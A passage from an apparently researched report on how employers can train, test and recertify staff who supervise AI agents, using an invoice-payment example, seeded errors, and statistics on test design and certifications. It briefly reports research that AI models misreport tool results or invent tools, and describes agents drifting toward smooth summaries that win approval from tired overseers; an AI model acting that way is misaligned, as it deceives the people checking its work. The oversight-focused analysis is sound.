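Both studies could be right, because they examined different situations. The Polish doctors worked without AI on some days and with it on others, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade after doctors stop using the software. If so, a clerk who normally relies on an agent might check invoices badly on a morning when it fails, but do much better after a few weeks of working by hand.

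A third study also found no general decline. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) describes 53 endoscopists who performed 4,712 colonoscopies over three years, with or without AI. In the examinations without AI, doctors who had started with high detection rates continued to improve, and those who had started with low rates showed no significant change. Patients were matched but not randomly assigned to the two kinds of examination. Pedersen and colleagues add that three years is long enough for doctors to improve for other reasons.

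Sánchez considers the Polish result an early signal and notes that it does not establish whether the loss lasts, whether a similar effect occurs in other specialties, or whether the cause is mental. The later studies make a large, permanent loss look less likely, but they do not rule out that people who are used to AI pay less attention when they work without it.

### Whether supervising wears away the ability to supervise

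The colonoscopy software only marks places to look, and the doctor still does the examination. Mitchell and colleagues, who argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", think AI agents pose a greater danger because they take over the task itself.

Supervisors need to know the work, stay aware of the agent's situation and habitually question what they see. People maintain these abilities by gathering evidence, comparing explanations and solving problems, but an agent does much of that for them. An experienced supervisor therefore gets less practice, and a newcomer may never learn the work well enough to judge it. This argument extends Bainbridge's ironies of automation to people who are supposed to approve an agent's actions.

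Mitchell and colleagues then describe how the problem could reinforce itself. Developers often use human approval to train or evaluate their systems. If tired supervisors approve whatever sounds confident, their approval can lead an agent to write smooth, simplified summaries. Those summaries make careful checking even less likely, so the next round of approvals is a worse guide to quality. This could happen without any developer intending it. The mechanism is plausible, but the paper reports no experiment that follows one group of supervisors and one agent through the whole cycle.

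The paper also includes the objection that people will adapt, as they did when they learned when to trust search engines and autocomplete. On this view, today's difficulties may be temporary, and an employer that redesigns every job around early findings would be solving a problem that is about to shrink.

Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for a person to judge, whereas an agent asks for permission to act in the middle of a long plan that is harder to follow. They add that people already report losing concentration and skill, and one study measured weaker connections between brain regions in people who wrote essays with a language model. They also argue that agents may change too quickly for people to adapt. The paper cites research in which training models to reason better also made them more likely to invent tools or misreport what a tool had done.

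The strongest reply is about speed. A clerk can learn an agent's usual behavior only if it stays the same for long enough, and an update can remove one familiar error while adding another. The difference between searching and supervising is weaker evidence, because it shows only that adaptation may be harder, not that it won't happen. Self-reports and brain measurements taken during essay writing are weaker still, because neither shows whether a supervisor catches fewer errors after six months.

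The evidence from other professions fits a more limited claim, that unused skills fade and mental skills seem especially vulnerable. But the 747 pilots retained much of their manual skill, and the Norwegian endoscopists showed no clear loss. How people supervise probably matters too, because predicting an agent's next step and checking the prediction gives practice that only pressing "approve" does not. A fair test would follow supervisors for a year and compare how many errors they catch at the start and the end, both with the agent running and when they do the work themselves.

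Mitchell and colleagues propose several remedies that resemble the rules for pilots, reactor operators and screeners. They recommend regular work without AI, rotation between assisted and unassisted tasks, and planting known errors in the agent's output. A supervisor who misses a planted error could take a break, change tasks or retrain. They warn that testing staff this way is a form of workplace surveillance and that employers might use the results for other purposes. Staff may also learn to catch planted errors without supervising any better.

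### How far the comparison with AI agents holds

A 24-month testing cycle makes sense for reactor operators partly because the plant will change little in two years. The model behind an office agent may be replaced within months. A clerk who passed a test in January could be supervising a system with different weaknesses by April, even though the screen looks the same.

Requalification programmes for reactor operators must keep them informed of changes to the plant's design and procedures. Under the newer framework, a simulator used for examinations must reproduce the reactor's most recent load of fuel, and the employer must promptly correct any differences it finds or justify leaving them. These rules work because engineers know what they changed. A company that buys an agent may not learn that the developer has replaced the model, and even the developer may not know what new errors the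 replacement makes. Renewing supervisors' licences on a fixed date would therefore not be enough to reproduce the nuclear system.

The failures of AI agents are also harder to list. Reactor engineers can name a loss of coolant or a stuck control rod and describe the correct response. Mitchell and colleagues point out that nobody can list every sequence of actions a flexible agent might take, because it is built to handle tasks that its makers did not spell out in advance. Staff can still usefully practice with errors their employer has already seen, but the experiment by Sauer and colleagues suggests that people who learn to expect one kind of failure may miss another.

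Many emergencies in aircraft and reactors, such as an engine failure or a loss of power, trigger alarms, so simulator exercises for them mainly test whether the crew responds correctly. Other defects, such as a plausible false invoice, trigger no alarm. A simulator exercise in stopping a runaway payment agent would test a useful skill, but it would not show whether the clerk can spot such an invoice.

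Airport screening is closer to the clerk's job in this respect. Screeners look for rare threats among ordinary bags, no complete list of those threats exists, and tests come unannounced during real work. An employer can add new test examples as criminals or AI agents change their methods. But unlike a bag, an invoice agent may already have acted on its mistake by the time the clerk checks it, so planted errors would have to be kept from sending real money.

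Nuclear operators need an elaborate simulator because they can't safely practice a dangerous loss of coolant on a real reactor. Testing a clerk who supervises an AI agent should be cheaper, because the company can run the actual agent on a copy of its accounts, with last year's invoices and no connection to the bank. The agent might not repeat an old error on demand, so the company needs to save the faulty drafts and records as they occur and show them to trainees exactly as the original clerk saw them.

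## Designing a training and recertification programme

An employer that has saved its AI agent's errors has much of the material for a good course, but few employers seem to teach with such a collection. Most of the AI training that companies describe publicly covers how AI works and how to write prompts. A programme for supervisors also needs practice on the agent's own mistakes, a test, and recertification, meaning a retest after a fixed time or a set event.

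### What employers teach now

The EU AI Office's *Living Repository of AI Literacy Practices* (2025) lists 28 programmes from members of the AI Pact, the European Commission's voluntary pledge scheme for companies. Of these, 14 were fully in place. A later edition, announced in the Commission's *Revamped repository of AI literacy practices*, lists more than 40.

One contributor, the small Dutch technology company AI & Partners, gives managers, technical staff, lawyers and front-line employees different material, partly through scenario-based exercises. It tracks the results with literacy assessments, user feedback and engagement measures, and periodically evaluates whether people can identify risks. It does not mention counting the errors that staff catch. The insurer Generali has run a similar programme since 2019. *EU AI Act AI Literacy Practices in insurance* describes basic online courses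 for all employees and more advanced ones for those who develop AI systems or work directly with them.

These programmes are examples of what organisations have done, and nobody has shown that they work. The European Commission's *Living repository to foster learning and exchange on AI literacy* (2025) states that publication does not imply that a programme has been endorsed or evaluated, and that copying one does not automatically create a presumption of compliance with Article 4.

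The bank BNY launched its first "digital employee", an AI agent, in 2025. In *Your AI agent can be a teammate*, Ferrazzi and Smith (2026) report that BNY onboards and continuously monitors such agents while its people remain accountable. They don't describe how those people learn to check the agents.

Surveys also suggest that training in supervising agents is uncommon. The Conference Board, a business research organisation, interviewed 35 company leaders and surveyed nearly 1,300 workers for a report released in July 2026. A third of the workers had taken their employer's AI training in the previous six months, and 28% said their employer offered none. Many organisations taught AI literacy and basic prompting, but far fewer taught agent management. Part of this gap may be harmless. The report's author told Dunham (*Why your AI training plan might already be outdated*, 2026) that many companies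 give ordinary staff chatbots but no agents, and people with no agent do not need to learn to supervise one.

Companies that do use agents also emphasise prompting. In KPMG's *AI Investment and Agent Deployment Hold Steady Amid Growing Focus on Pragmatism* (2026), 65% of 204 leaders of large US companies called teaching prompt skills the most important way to train employees to work with agents. In a separate group of 100 banking leaders, 41% named human oversight skills among their biggest challenges in deploying agents. HRO Today reported that 49% of respondents to an earlier survey were creating sandboxes, closed environments where staff can try out an agent without affecting real work. A sandbox could teach supervision well if the agent in it made realistic mistakes.

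Human Resources Director's *One-third of workers lack training on agentic AI* reports two surveys from December 2025 that asked specifically about agents. Among 379 human resources professionals, 18% said their organisation had delivered formal training on agents, and 16% said nobody was yet responsible for overseeing them. Among 1,000 workers, 36% said their employer had trained them to work effectively with agents. The two groups may have been describing different employers, and the training workers reported may have covered little more than how to give an agent clear instructions.

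In Deloitte's *AI Agents are Only the Beginning* (2026), only 25% of 501 US leaders whose companies were at least piloting agents considered their workforce prepared. All these figures are opinions or counts of courses, and none measures how many employers test whether staff catch an agent's errors.

### Three tiers of training

An employer can give different staff different courses. *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (2026), a proposal by the think tank Interface for applying Article 4, sorts people into tiers by how they interact with AI and what could go wrong, not by job title or seniority. Each tier includes the ones below it.

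| Tier | People | What they learn | What the employer records |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | All relevant staff and contractors | What AI is, which systems the organisation uses, the main risks, and whom to tell about a problem | Awareness training or something equivalent |
| L1 | People whose job requires an AI system | The system's limits and typical failures, how to verify its output, and when to refer a problem | Training on that system, with written reasons for choosing it |
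| L2 | People who operate or oversee high-risk systems | How to monitor the system, recognise malfunctions and bias, and intervene | A competence assessment and the person's assignment, reviewed at least yearly or when the system changes |

The top tier comes closest to what a supervisor needs, because it requires evidence of competence and ties the review to changes in the system. But it covers only high-risk systems under the AI Act. A clerk who supervises an invoice agent would normally fall into L1, which requires only a training record and a written explanation from the employer. An employer worried about its own losses could sensibly apply L2 to anyone whose agent can take costly actions that are hard to reverse.

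Interface advises against introducing a certificate of AI literacy until there are validated tests, because an early certificate could become a formality and encourage untested courses. It cites a review that found the existing validated scales suited students and the general public. An employer can still test its own clerks on its own agent, since other companies don't need to rely on the result.

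### Building the course

Designing the programme starts with a list of everything the agent can do, the harm each mistake would cause and where a person could find evidence of the mistake. For an invoice agent, part of the list might look like this.

| Error | Can the company undo it? | Where the clerk finds the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Payment to a fraudster's bank account | Only if the bank recalls the money in time | The supplier's earlier record and a telephone call |
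| Same invoice paid twice | Usually, through a refund | Earlier payments to that supplier |
| Payment for more goods than arrived | Usually, through a credit note | The goods receipt |
| Invoice never entered | Yes, perhaps with a late fee | The mailbox, because the agent's own list omits it |

For some rows, the employer may decide to remove a permission from the agent instead of training anyone. In a September 2026 survey by KPMG, 49% of organisations had defined high-risk situations in which AI may not decide by itself. If software holds every payment to a changed bank account until someone has phoned the supplier, the company depends less on a clerk's alertness.

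The employer then chooses people who know the work. As a test, candidates could match 30 invoices without the agent, and anyone who misses many discrepancies needs accounts training first. Mitchell and colleagues add that an overseer should not benefit from the approval. A purchasing manager who wants a favoured supplier paid quickly is a poor choice to check that supplier's invoices, even if they know the goods well.

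Lessons about the agent should cover its actual failures, with two or three saved examples of each and the document that reveals it. The wording of the lessons may matter too. Ferrazzi and Smith cite research by Emma Wiles of Boston University, in which people caught 18% fewer errors when the work supposedly came from an "AI employee" than when it came from a chatbot. Ferrazzi and Smith would keep the language of teamwork and set clearer expectations about oversight. Dropping the word "employee" from the course is easier and removes nothing the clerk needs.

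Practice should take up most of the course. Trainees work through recorded runs and learn after each decision whether it was right. Early sessions should contain many errors so that trainees learn to recognise them, with fewer in later sessions because errors are rare at work. The cases should also include correct invoices that look odd, such as one with a genuine change of address, so that trainees don't learn to stop everything unusual. Since practice with one kind of failure may not prepare people for another, the trainer should include several kinds and reserve one kind for the test.

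For a few sessions, trainees should also note the supplier, amount and bank account from the invoice before they open the agent's draft. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this order because it keeps the agent's answer from anchoring the trainee's own. The double work adds little burden in a course.

Staff need separate practice in stopping the agent, because many people do not know how their organisation would do it. ISACA's *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026) polled specialists in fields such as IT audit and security, who probably know at least as much about this as clerks do. It found that 56% did not know how long it would take to halt an AI system after a security incident, and 39% did not know whether their organisation had a documented way to shut one down or override it.

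Recovery needs practice too, because it can take far longer than the mistake, as it did at PocketOS. In a drill for invoice clerks, the trainer could start a payment run on a copy of the accounts and introduce a fault halfway through. The clerk has to stop the right run, list the payments that went out, tell the bank and restart without paying anyone twice. A drill often also exposes problems with the recovery arrangements, such as a bank contact who left last year.

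Someone who passes should receive permission for a named system and named actions, much as a pilot's type rating covers one model of aircraft. Putting this permission in writing also settles who is responsible. For example, a clerk might be allowed to approve supplier matches and payments up to €10,000 in the invoice agent, and to stop any run without asking, but not to unblock new suppliers. The same clerk would need further training before supervising a recruitment agent.

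### Keeping the skill up to date

Once people are supervising real work, the employer can test them by planting known errors in it, called seeded errors. For example, the software adds a draft containing an error to a clerk's queue. After the clerk approves or rejects it, the software reveals that it was a test and records the result. Airports test their baggage screeners in much the same way.

Seeded errors measure the hit rate directly, because the employer knows where the errors are. They don't measure false alarms, so somebody also has to recheck a sample of the drafts that clerks stopped.

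Software can easily collect other signs. Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking whether people spend less time on each review while approving just as much, whether they disagree with the agent less as a session goes on, and whether they still ask for more information when the stakes rise. Each sign can have an innocent explanation. A clerk may review faster after learning where to look, or disagree less because the agent has improved. These figures are useful for deciding whose work to examine, but too ambiguous to justify withdrawing someone's permission.

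Clerks should also match a batch of invoices by hand at regular intervals, since mental skills fade without use. The invoices still get processed, only more slowly. Rotating between checking drafts, phoning suppliers and working unassisted gives clerks a rest from the screen. If anyone has to watch a live payment run, a colleague should take over after about half an hour, the limit that vigilance experiments suggest for watching uneventful displays. Nobody has established a similar limit for people who review drafts at their own pace.

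A fixed renewal date catches gradual decline, but four other events can make an earlier test out of date:

- the provider changes the model behind the agent
- the agent gains a new permission
- the supervisor returns from a long absence
- the supervisor misses too many seeded errors

Buyers can find out about a new model by requiring notice in the contract and by testing the agent themselves. Mitchell and colleagues recommend giving agents tasks with a known correct output, or impossible ones, such as summarising a deleted file, to see whether the agent reports that it can't do them. A company could run the same 20 old invoices through its agent every Monday. If the drafts suddenly look different, something has probably changed, and the supervisors need to know.

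### Objections to testing people at work

An employer can ease staff worries about surveillance by telling them in advance that it runs tests, agreeing in writing what the results are for, and showing managers only team averages unless someone falls below a published limit. Repeated misses have to affect permission to supervise, so the employer cannot honestly promise that results will never matter, but it can promise that they will not affect pay and that it will respond to a bad result by first looking at the workload. If most of the team misses the same error, the screen or the schedule is a more likely cause than carelessness.

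Staff may also game the tests. Mitchell and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being reliable once people aim at it. Clerks could warn each other about a planted invoice, or notice that planted invoices always come from the same invented supplier. Planting copies of real errors, and giving different clerks different ones, makes this harder. The employer should also have an expert recheck some approved drafts. If clerks catch nearly every planted error but the expert keeps finding real errors in drafts they approved, the clerks have learned to recognise the tests.

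A more dangerous failure is for a planted error to get through review and trigger a real payment. To prevent this, the false draft should exist only in the review screen, not in the accounts. It should also carry a hidden tag that makes the payment system reject it, and expire at the end of the day. The software must reveal the test as soon as the clerk decides, even if the clerk caught the error. Otherwise the clerk may phone a real supplier about an invented discrepancy.

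Small offices can reasonably object to the cost. A firm with one clerk and 50 invoices a week would spend more on preparing tests than it could save. It would do better to let the agent prepare drafts but not make payments.

### A worked example for ten clerks

Suppose ten clerks supervise a company's invoice agents. Software approves routine drafts and sends each clerk 60 doubtful ones a day, or 300 a week. About 5% of these are wrong, and each review takes three minutes. These figures are illustrative, and each company would have to replace them with its own.

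| Part of the course | Hours per clerk | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Matching invoices with the agent off | 2 | 30 invoices |
| Learning the agent's failures | 3 | 20 saved errors |
| Practice with feedback, in four sessions | 8 | 120 drafts, of which 10, 8, 4 and 2 per session are wrong |
| Stopping and recovery | 3 | 3 drills |
| Test | 4 | 60 drafts, of which 20 are wrong, and one drill |

To pass, a clerk must catch at least 16 of the 20 errors (a hit rate of 80%), wrongly stop no more than 2 of the 40 correct drafts (a false-alarm rate of 5%), catch every changed bank account and complete the drill without paying anyone twice. With the same costs and rates of repair and damage as in the earlier calculations, reviewing 1,000 drafts at this standard takes 50 hours and saves about €6,820, so it is well worth doing.

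That calculation does not show that 80% is the right standard. In the experiments with programmers and web-browsing agents, people often caught only about half of the errors, so a company that set this standard without a trial might find that most of its clerks fail. Two experienced clerks should take the test first. If they cannot pass it, the company should change the agent's checks or permissions before it blames the team. Twenty errors are also a small sample, so chance will decide some results close to 80%.

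After the test, each clerk receives two seeded errors a week, or 24 in a quarter of 12 working weeks. The clerks also spend two hours a month matching invoices by hand and one hour a quarter on newly discovered failures. Further tests depend on these events:

| Event | What the clerk does |
|---|---|
| 12 months since the last full test | Takes a full test with new cases |
| New model | Takes a half-day course and a short test before supervising it |
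| New permission for the agent | Takes a drill and a test on that action, and keeps existing permissions meanwhile |
| More than 90 days away | Works one day under a colleague's direction and repeats one practice session |
| Fewer than 15 of 24 seeded errors caught in a quarter | Discusses workload and attention with the trainer, practises, and retakes the test |

The last limit allows for chance. A clerk who truly catches 80% of errors would fall below it in about 1% of quarters, while one whose hit rate had dropped to 50% would fall below it in about 85%. A rule based on three misses in a row would work badly because, with 96 seeded errors a year, almost half of all clerks with an 80% hit rate would have such a run at some point in the year.

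In September the provider replaces the model. The company first runs 500 old invoices through the new version on a copy of its accounts, and an expert compares the drafts with the correct entries. A failure that affects one invoice in 100 should appear about five times, but a failure that affects one in 1,000 has a 61% chance of not appearing, so this check cannot find every new weakness.

Until enough clerks have qualified to cover every shift, the new agent may prepare drafts but not make payments. Each clerk spends an hour learning the changes, practises on 20 drafts and takes a test of 30 more, ten of which contain the new kinds of error. To pass, a clerk must catch at least eight of the ten and wrongly stop no more than one of the other 20, which are correct. The date of the full annual test stays the same, because the short test covers only what changed. For the first month, an expert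 also rechecks more of the approved drafts, looking for failures that the 500 invoices did not reveal.

| Work in the first year | Hours for the team |
|---|---|
| Initial course and test | 200 |
| Preparing 480 practice, test and seeded cases, at 15 minutes each | 120 |
| Quarterly sessions | 40 |
| Reviewing seeded errors | 48 |
| Rechecking 50 stopped drafts a week | 120 |
| Comparing the new model on 500 invoices | 25 |
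| Half-day course on the new model | 40 |
| Total | 593 |

This is about 3% of the team's working year, if each clerk works 48 weeks of 37.5 hours. It leaves out the manual matching, which produces finished work, and the extra rechecking after the model change.

The programme's general methods have more support than its numbers.

| Choice | Evidence | Left to judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting people who know accounts | More skilled programmers fixed more silent defects, in one small experiment | Whether the same holds for invoices |
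| Practice on real failures | People who had experienced failures in training checked more, in one small experiment | 120 drafts and 24 errors |
| Limiting false alarms as well as misses | A short lesson made pupils reject more correct advice without clearly improving detection | Limits of 80% and 5% |
| Seeded errors in live work | Bursts of frequent targets reduced misses in visual search, but increased false alarms | Two a week |
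| Manual matching | Unused skills fade, mental ones especially | Two hours a month |
| Recovery drills | Long use in aviation and nuclear power, without a comparison group | Three drills |
| Annual test, and a day's supervision after 90 days away | None for these intervals | Both, adapted from other professions |
| Test after a model change | No trial | The whole rule, which assumes that new models fail in new ways |

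### Evaluating the programme

Employers commonly judge a course by staff feedback and quiz results. Both are useful, since a confusing course will probably teach little and a clerk who cannot name the agent's failures is unlikely to look for them. But like the Estonian pupils, clerks may feel they have learned a lot without catching more errors, so the company also has to measure the errors they catch in their daily work.

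A staggered rollout largely separates the effect of the course from other changes, at little extra cost. A simple before-and-after comparison would be misleading, because the agent may have improved, the busy season may have ended, or the clerks may have got used to seeded errors. In the example, all ten clerks start receiving seeded errors in January, before anyone takes the course. Two clerks take it at the start of each month from February to June, in an order drawn by lot. Those still waiting continue to supervise under the existing rules. In any month from February to May, the company can compare trained and untrained clerks working with the same agent. The annual tests are then spread over five months too, so the whole team is never away at once.

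Between January and June, the ten clerks would work a combined 30 months untrained and 30 months trained, with about 240 seeded errors in each condition. Suppose they catch 144 errors (60%) when untrained and 180 (75%) when trained. If each error were an independent trial, the plausible range for the improvement would be about 7 to 23 percentage points. The true uncertainty is greater because the results come from only ten people and most of the trained months come later. The analysis therefore has to compare trained and untrained clerks within the same month. A real improvement of five percentage points would probably go undetected.

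The company can use the rechecked drafts to count how many of the stopped drafts were correct. A clerk at the pass standard stops about 26 drafts a week, of which 12 are wrong and 14 correct. If the hit rate rises after training but the number of correct drafts stopped also rises sharply, the course has mainly made clerks more suspicious. If clerks do well in the test but catch no more seeded errors at work, more lessons are unlikely to help, and the company should find out whether clerks actually have three minutes for each draft. Companies that use the same agent could pool their results to detect smaller improvements than they could with ten clerks.

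## Certificates and whether they measure the skill

A company can test its current clerks on its own invoice agent, but when it hires a new one, it may have only the applicant's certificates to go by. Professional bodies now sell credentials in AI audit, risk, security and governance, and software vendors certify people on their agent products. None of the credentials compared here appears to require candidates to catch errors in an agent's live work. Such a test would be hard to build, partly because candidates could use AI to pass it.

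### Four kinds of credential

A certificate of attendance records that someone took part in a course. A vendor badge shows that someone met a software company's requirements for one of its products. Certification is an examining body's decision that a person meets a set standard, and it usually expires. A licence is the legal permission required to do a job, such as flying an airliner. The laws described earlier create no licence for supervising AI agents, so an applicant can offer only attendance certificates, badges and certifications.

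The terms "certification" and "certificate" are easy to confuse. ISACA, a professional body for IT auditors and security specialists, lists certifications such as Advanced in AI Risk separately from certificates such as AI Fundamentals, but an applicant with either could truthfully mention an ISACA certificate in an interview. Interviewers can learn more by asking what the applicant had to do, who judged it and when.

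### What accreditation adds

Independent accreditors inspect some certifying bodies against ISO/IEC 17024, an international standard for organisations that certify people. A body that meets the standard bases its certification on an analysis of the job, examines candidates fairly and securely, hears appeals and sets rules for renewal. Under the standard, teaching and certifying within one organisation counts as a threat to impartiality, because a body that sells a course has a reason to pass the people who bought it.

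Accreditation is therefore good evidence that the certifier runs a proper examination. It does not show that certified people do better work than others, because a certifier can meet the standard without tracking how its candidates perform in their jobs. The standard also allows renewal through further education or proof of continued work, without a new examination. Accreditation covers particular certifications, so an employer should check the accreditor's register for the exact one. An accredited exam in AI governance could suit a governance manager's job very well without testing whether the holder would notice a changed bank account.

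### What the AI credentials require

ISACA's AI certifications are for people who already hold a professional qualification. Advanced in AI Audit is open to ISACA's own certified auditors, and to accountants and internal auditors who work in IT audit or advice. The exam has 90 multiple-choice questions and lasts two and a half hours, according to an ISACA brochure. ISACA's *CISMs and CISSPs can now pursue the Advanced in AI Security Management* describes a similar credential for certified security managers. Advanced in AI Risk is for holders of certain risk, security, audit and accounting qualifications. Candidates take that exam on a computer, either at a test centre or under remote supervision. A payments clerk who is good at catching false invoices could not earn any of these certifications without one of the required qualifications.

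Two more certifications are expected in early 2027. *AI Training Critical as Governance Challenges Grow* (Maundrill, 2026) reported that ISACA was taking applications for the trial phase of an AI governance certification, which its strategy chief, Chris Dimitriadis, described as an umbrella over the work of security, audit and risk staff. *First ISC2 AI Security Certification Expected for Early 2027* (Poireault, 2026) reported that ISC2, another certifying body, was looking for 3,000 volunteers to sit a pilot exam in AI security.

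Two other credentials are for very different audiences. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, launched its Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional certification (AIGP) in 2024 for anyone who works on AI governance, with no earlier qualification required. Salesforce certifies "Agentforce Specialists", who set up and manage agents built with its own software. The table gives the AIGP's rules at launch and Salesforce's rules in 2025. Both organisations may have changed them since.

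| Credential | Audience | Exam | Renewal | Must candidates catch errors in an agent's live work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISACA Advanced in AI Audit | Qualified auditors and accountants | 90 multiple-choice questions | 30 hours of continuing education over three years | No |
| ISACA Advanced in AI Risk | Qualified risk, security, audit and accounting professionals | Computer-based exam | 30 hours of continuing education over three years, and an annual fee | No such task in ISACA's description |
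| IAPP AIGP | Anyone working on AI governance | 100 multiple-choice questions | 20 hours of continuing education over two years, and a fee | No |
| Salesforce Agentforce Specialist | People who set up and manage Salesforce agents | 60 multiple-choice questions | Online update module each year | No |

ISACA's renewal rule for the AAIR mostly measures time spent. *How do I maintain my AAIR?* requires at least 10 hours of education each year, and ISACA accepts an attendance roster as proof if it audits a holder's claim. Holders who complete the hours, pay the fee and follow the ethics code do not have to retake the exam. Those who lose the credential for falling short on education must retake it if their appeal fails. Under ISACA's revised rules for 2027, all 30 hours for the audit and security credentials must relate to the exam's subjects. For ISACA's certifications in general, *CPE Policy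 Changes for 2027* counts classes, conferences, teaching and writing exam questions. These activities can keep someone informed, but they do not test whether the person is still competent.

Candidates can also apply for the certification up to five years after passing the AI risk or AI audit exam, by which time AI agents will have changed several times.

The credentials still have some value. An auditor who checks whether a company has limited its agents' permissions needs to know about controls, and a written exam can test that knowledge. Multiple-choice questions can even test part of a supervisor's job, such as finding the wrong entry in a draft. But the candidate knows from the question that there is an error to find, while a clerk at work may see 99 correct drafts for each wrong one.

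### When the AI can pass the test

A more realistic test would let candidates use AI, as they do at work, but a candidate could then paste the task into the AI and hand in its reply. Peh and colleagues argue that if the reply is good enough to pass, the score measures the AI. They work for the Straits Institute for Applied AI, which is developing a commercial test, the SIAA Standard. This gives them an interest in showing that existing tests fall short, but their mathematics doesn't depend on that interest.

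They define the AI floor, c, as the success rate of the best shortcut that takes little effort and none of the skill. If F is the chance that a candidate can do the human part of a task, and everyone else falls back on the shortcut, the chance of passing is

P = F + (1 − F) × c = c + (1 − c) × F

Test designers already use this formula to account for guessing on multiple-choice questions. With four options, a blind guess is right about a quarter of the time. An AI floor can be anywhere from 0 to 1, depending on how well the model can do the task.

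Suppose 100 candidates take an item whose difficulty equals their ability, so F is one half. Fifty of them have the skill and pass. If c is 0.5, 25 of the other 50 also pass by copying the AI's answer. The examiner sees 75 passes and cannot tell which 25 were copied.

The statistical term for how precisely an item measures ability is information. It equals the square of the slope of P, as ability rises, divided by P × (1 − P). The floor multiplies the slope by (1 − c), and it multiplies the chance of failing by the same amount. After cancelling, the share of the original information that remains is

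(1 − c) × F ÷ P = 1 − c ÷ P

When c is 0.5 and P is 0.75, each item keeps only one third of its information about a candidate's skill, so the test needs three times as many items to measure people equally well. The loss is greater for weaker candidates, because most of their passes come from the AI.

| AI floor | Information left at the item's own difficulty | Items needed for the same precision | Information left for a candidate with a 10% chance of doing the human part |
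|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 82% | 1.2 times | 47% |
| 0.2 | 67% | 1.5 times | 29% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 3 times | 9% |
| 0.9 | 5% | 19 times | 1% |

An examiner can estimate the floor, meaning the score the AI gets without a candidate's help, by giving it the task repeatedly and marking its replies before any candidate sees the task. Peh and colleagues did this about 700 times while designing their first questions. The AI coped with many features that make a task harder for people, including conflicting figures, calculations with several steps and rules buried in the materials. In one trial, an agent worked overnight on messages that included refund demands and fake instructions to cancel orders. It acted safely even when its own instructions were a single line, so the task could not distinguish candidates who write good instructions from those who write bad ones.

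Testing only the simplest shortcut underestimates how well a candidate can score without the skill. Ten of 16 questions seemed safe against a candidate who pasted in the task and sent back the reply. Only three of those ten held up in every condition against the best shortcuts the researchers could devise, such as pasting the task in pieces or passing on each new message.

The safest tasks are those that candidates cannot pass by copying the AI's output. For example, a candidate who only hands in the AI's text cannot pass an item that requires them to stop a payment run at the right moment, though one who keeps asking the AI what to do next might. Peh and colleagues also switch off the AI after candidates submit their work, then question them about it. They cite a study in which about a third of programming students struggled to explain their own code, including many whose code had passed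 every test.

These methods looked promising in simulation, where only one of 155 plain copies of the AI's work reached the passing standard. The researchers have not yet published results from real candidates. They also screen each new question with only five runs. Even if all five copies fail, that shows only that a plain copy's chance of passing is below 0.45.

An employer can avoid the AI floor by testing clerks on saved drafts without an assistant. This works for testing whether clerks notice errors, but not whether they can direct an agent. If clerks may use an AI checker at work, and it catches a planted error every time, the employer should build that check into the software and test clerks on the errors it misses.

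### Why a new model requires new checks

The floor depends on both the task and the model. Suppose a test has 20 items, each with a floor of 0.1, and a pass mark of 14. Someone with none of the skill who copied all the model's answers would get two right on average and have practically no chance of passing. If a new model raised each floor to 0.6, the same person would get 12 right on average and pass about a quarter of the time, even though the questions and pass mark hadn't changed.

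A new model can also lower the score that a candidate gets by copying the AI, if it makes a mistake that the old one avoided. The examiner therefore has to run every item through the new model, drop those that have become too easy to copy, and keep some questions in both versions of the exam so that scores can be compared. Small changes in wording can matter too. In one task, Peh and colleagues added six facts that didn't change what a person had to do, and the AI then left a telltale fault in 4 out of 10 full copies, down from 9 out of 10.

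Testing clerks on drafts saved from the agent's earlier work prevents them from getting a minimum score through the AI's ability alone, but the drafts go out of date. After the agent is updated, a clerk may pass by finding errors that it no longer makes.

### How many errors a test needs

A clerk must catch 29 out of 29 planted errors to show, with 95% confidence, a miss rate below 10%. If the clerk's true miss rate were exactly 10%, the chance of catching all n planted errors would be 0.9ⁿ, which is 5.2% for 28 errors and 4.7% for 29. Peh and colleagues use the same arithmetic to calculate how many failed copying attempts would show that an AI floor is below 0.10.

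| Miss rate to rule out | Errors needed if the clerk misses none | Errors needed if the clerk misses one |
|---|---|---|
| 50% or more | 5 | 8 |
| 20% or more | 14 | 22 |
| 10% or more | 29 | 46 |
| 5% or more | 59 | 93 |
| 1% or more | 299 | 473 |

Without planted errors, such a test would take far too long. If one draft in 100 is wrong, a clerk would have to review about 2,900 drafts to see 29 errors, which takes 145 hours at three minutes each. Making one draft in three wrong cuts this to 87 drafts and under four and a half hours. But because of the prevalence effect, clerks would then probably catch a larger share of errors than they do at work. The arithmetic is also valid only if the errors are a fair sample of those the agent makes, since a clerk who catches 29 duplicate invoices may still miss changed bank accounts.

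Requiring a perfect score fails many good people. A clerk who truly catches 95% of errors has only a 23% chance of catching all 29. The programme proposed earlier for ten clerks sets the pass mark at 16 out of 20, which fails fewer good clerks but makes a pass weaker evidence of skill. A score of exactly 16 shows, with 95% confidence, only that the clerk catches more than about 60% of errors. Someone who catches 70% of errors would pass this part of the test about 24% of the time, and someone who catches 80% would fail it about 37% of the time. This uncertainty is one reason to keep planting errors in daily work, where evidence builds up over a year.

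A test must also score false alarms, or a clerk could pass by rejecting every draft. To show with 95% confidence that a clerk wrongly stops fewer than 5% of correct drafts, the test needs 59 correct drafts, and the clerk must stop none of them. This brings the complete test to 88 drafts. Some of the correct drafts should look suspicious, such as an unusually large invoice that matches its order. Peh and colleagues include surprising but true statements in their test, and candidates pass only if they catch the errors and leave correct content unchanged.

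### Setting the pass mark

Examiners often set pass marks by the Angoff method, in which experts imagine a borderline candidate, someone only just competent enough for the job. For each item, each expert estimates the chance that this person would succeed. The pass mark is the sum of the average estimates:

pass mark = average for item 1 + average for item 2 + … + average for the last item

Suppose three experienced accounts staff judge five planted errors.

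| Error in the draft | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price higher than on the order | 95% | 90% | 85% | 90% |
| Quantity higher than on the goods receipt | 85% | 80% | 75% | 80% |
| Duplicate invoice | 80% | 75% | 70% | 75% |
| Credit note entered as an invoice | 65% | 60% | 55% | 60% |
| Wrong tax rate | 50% | 40% | 45% | 45% |

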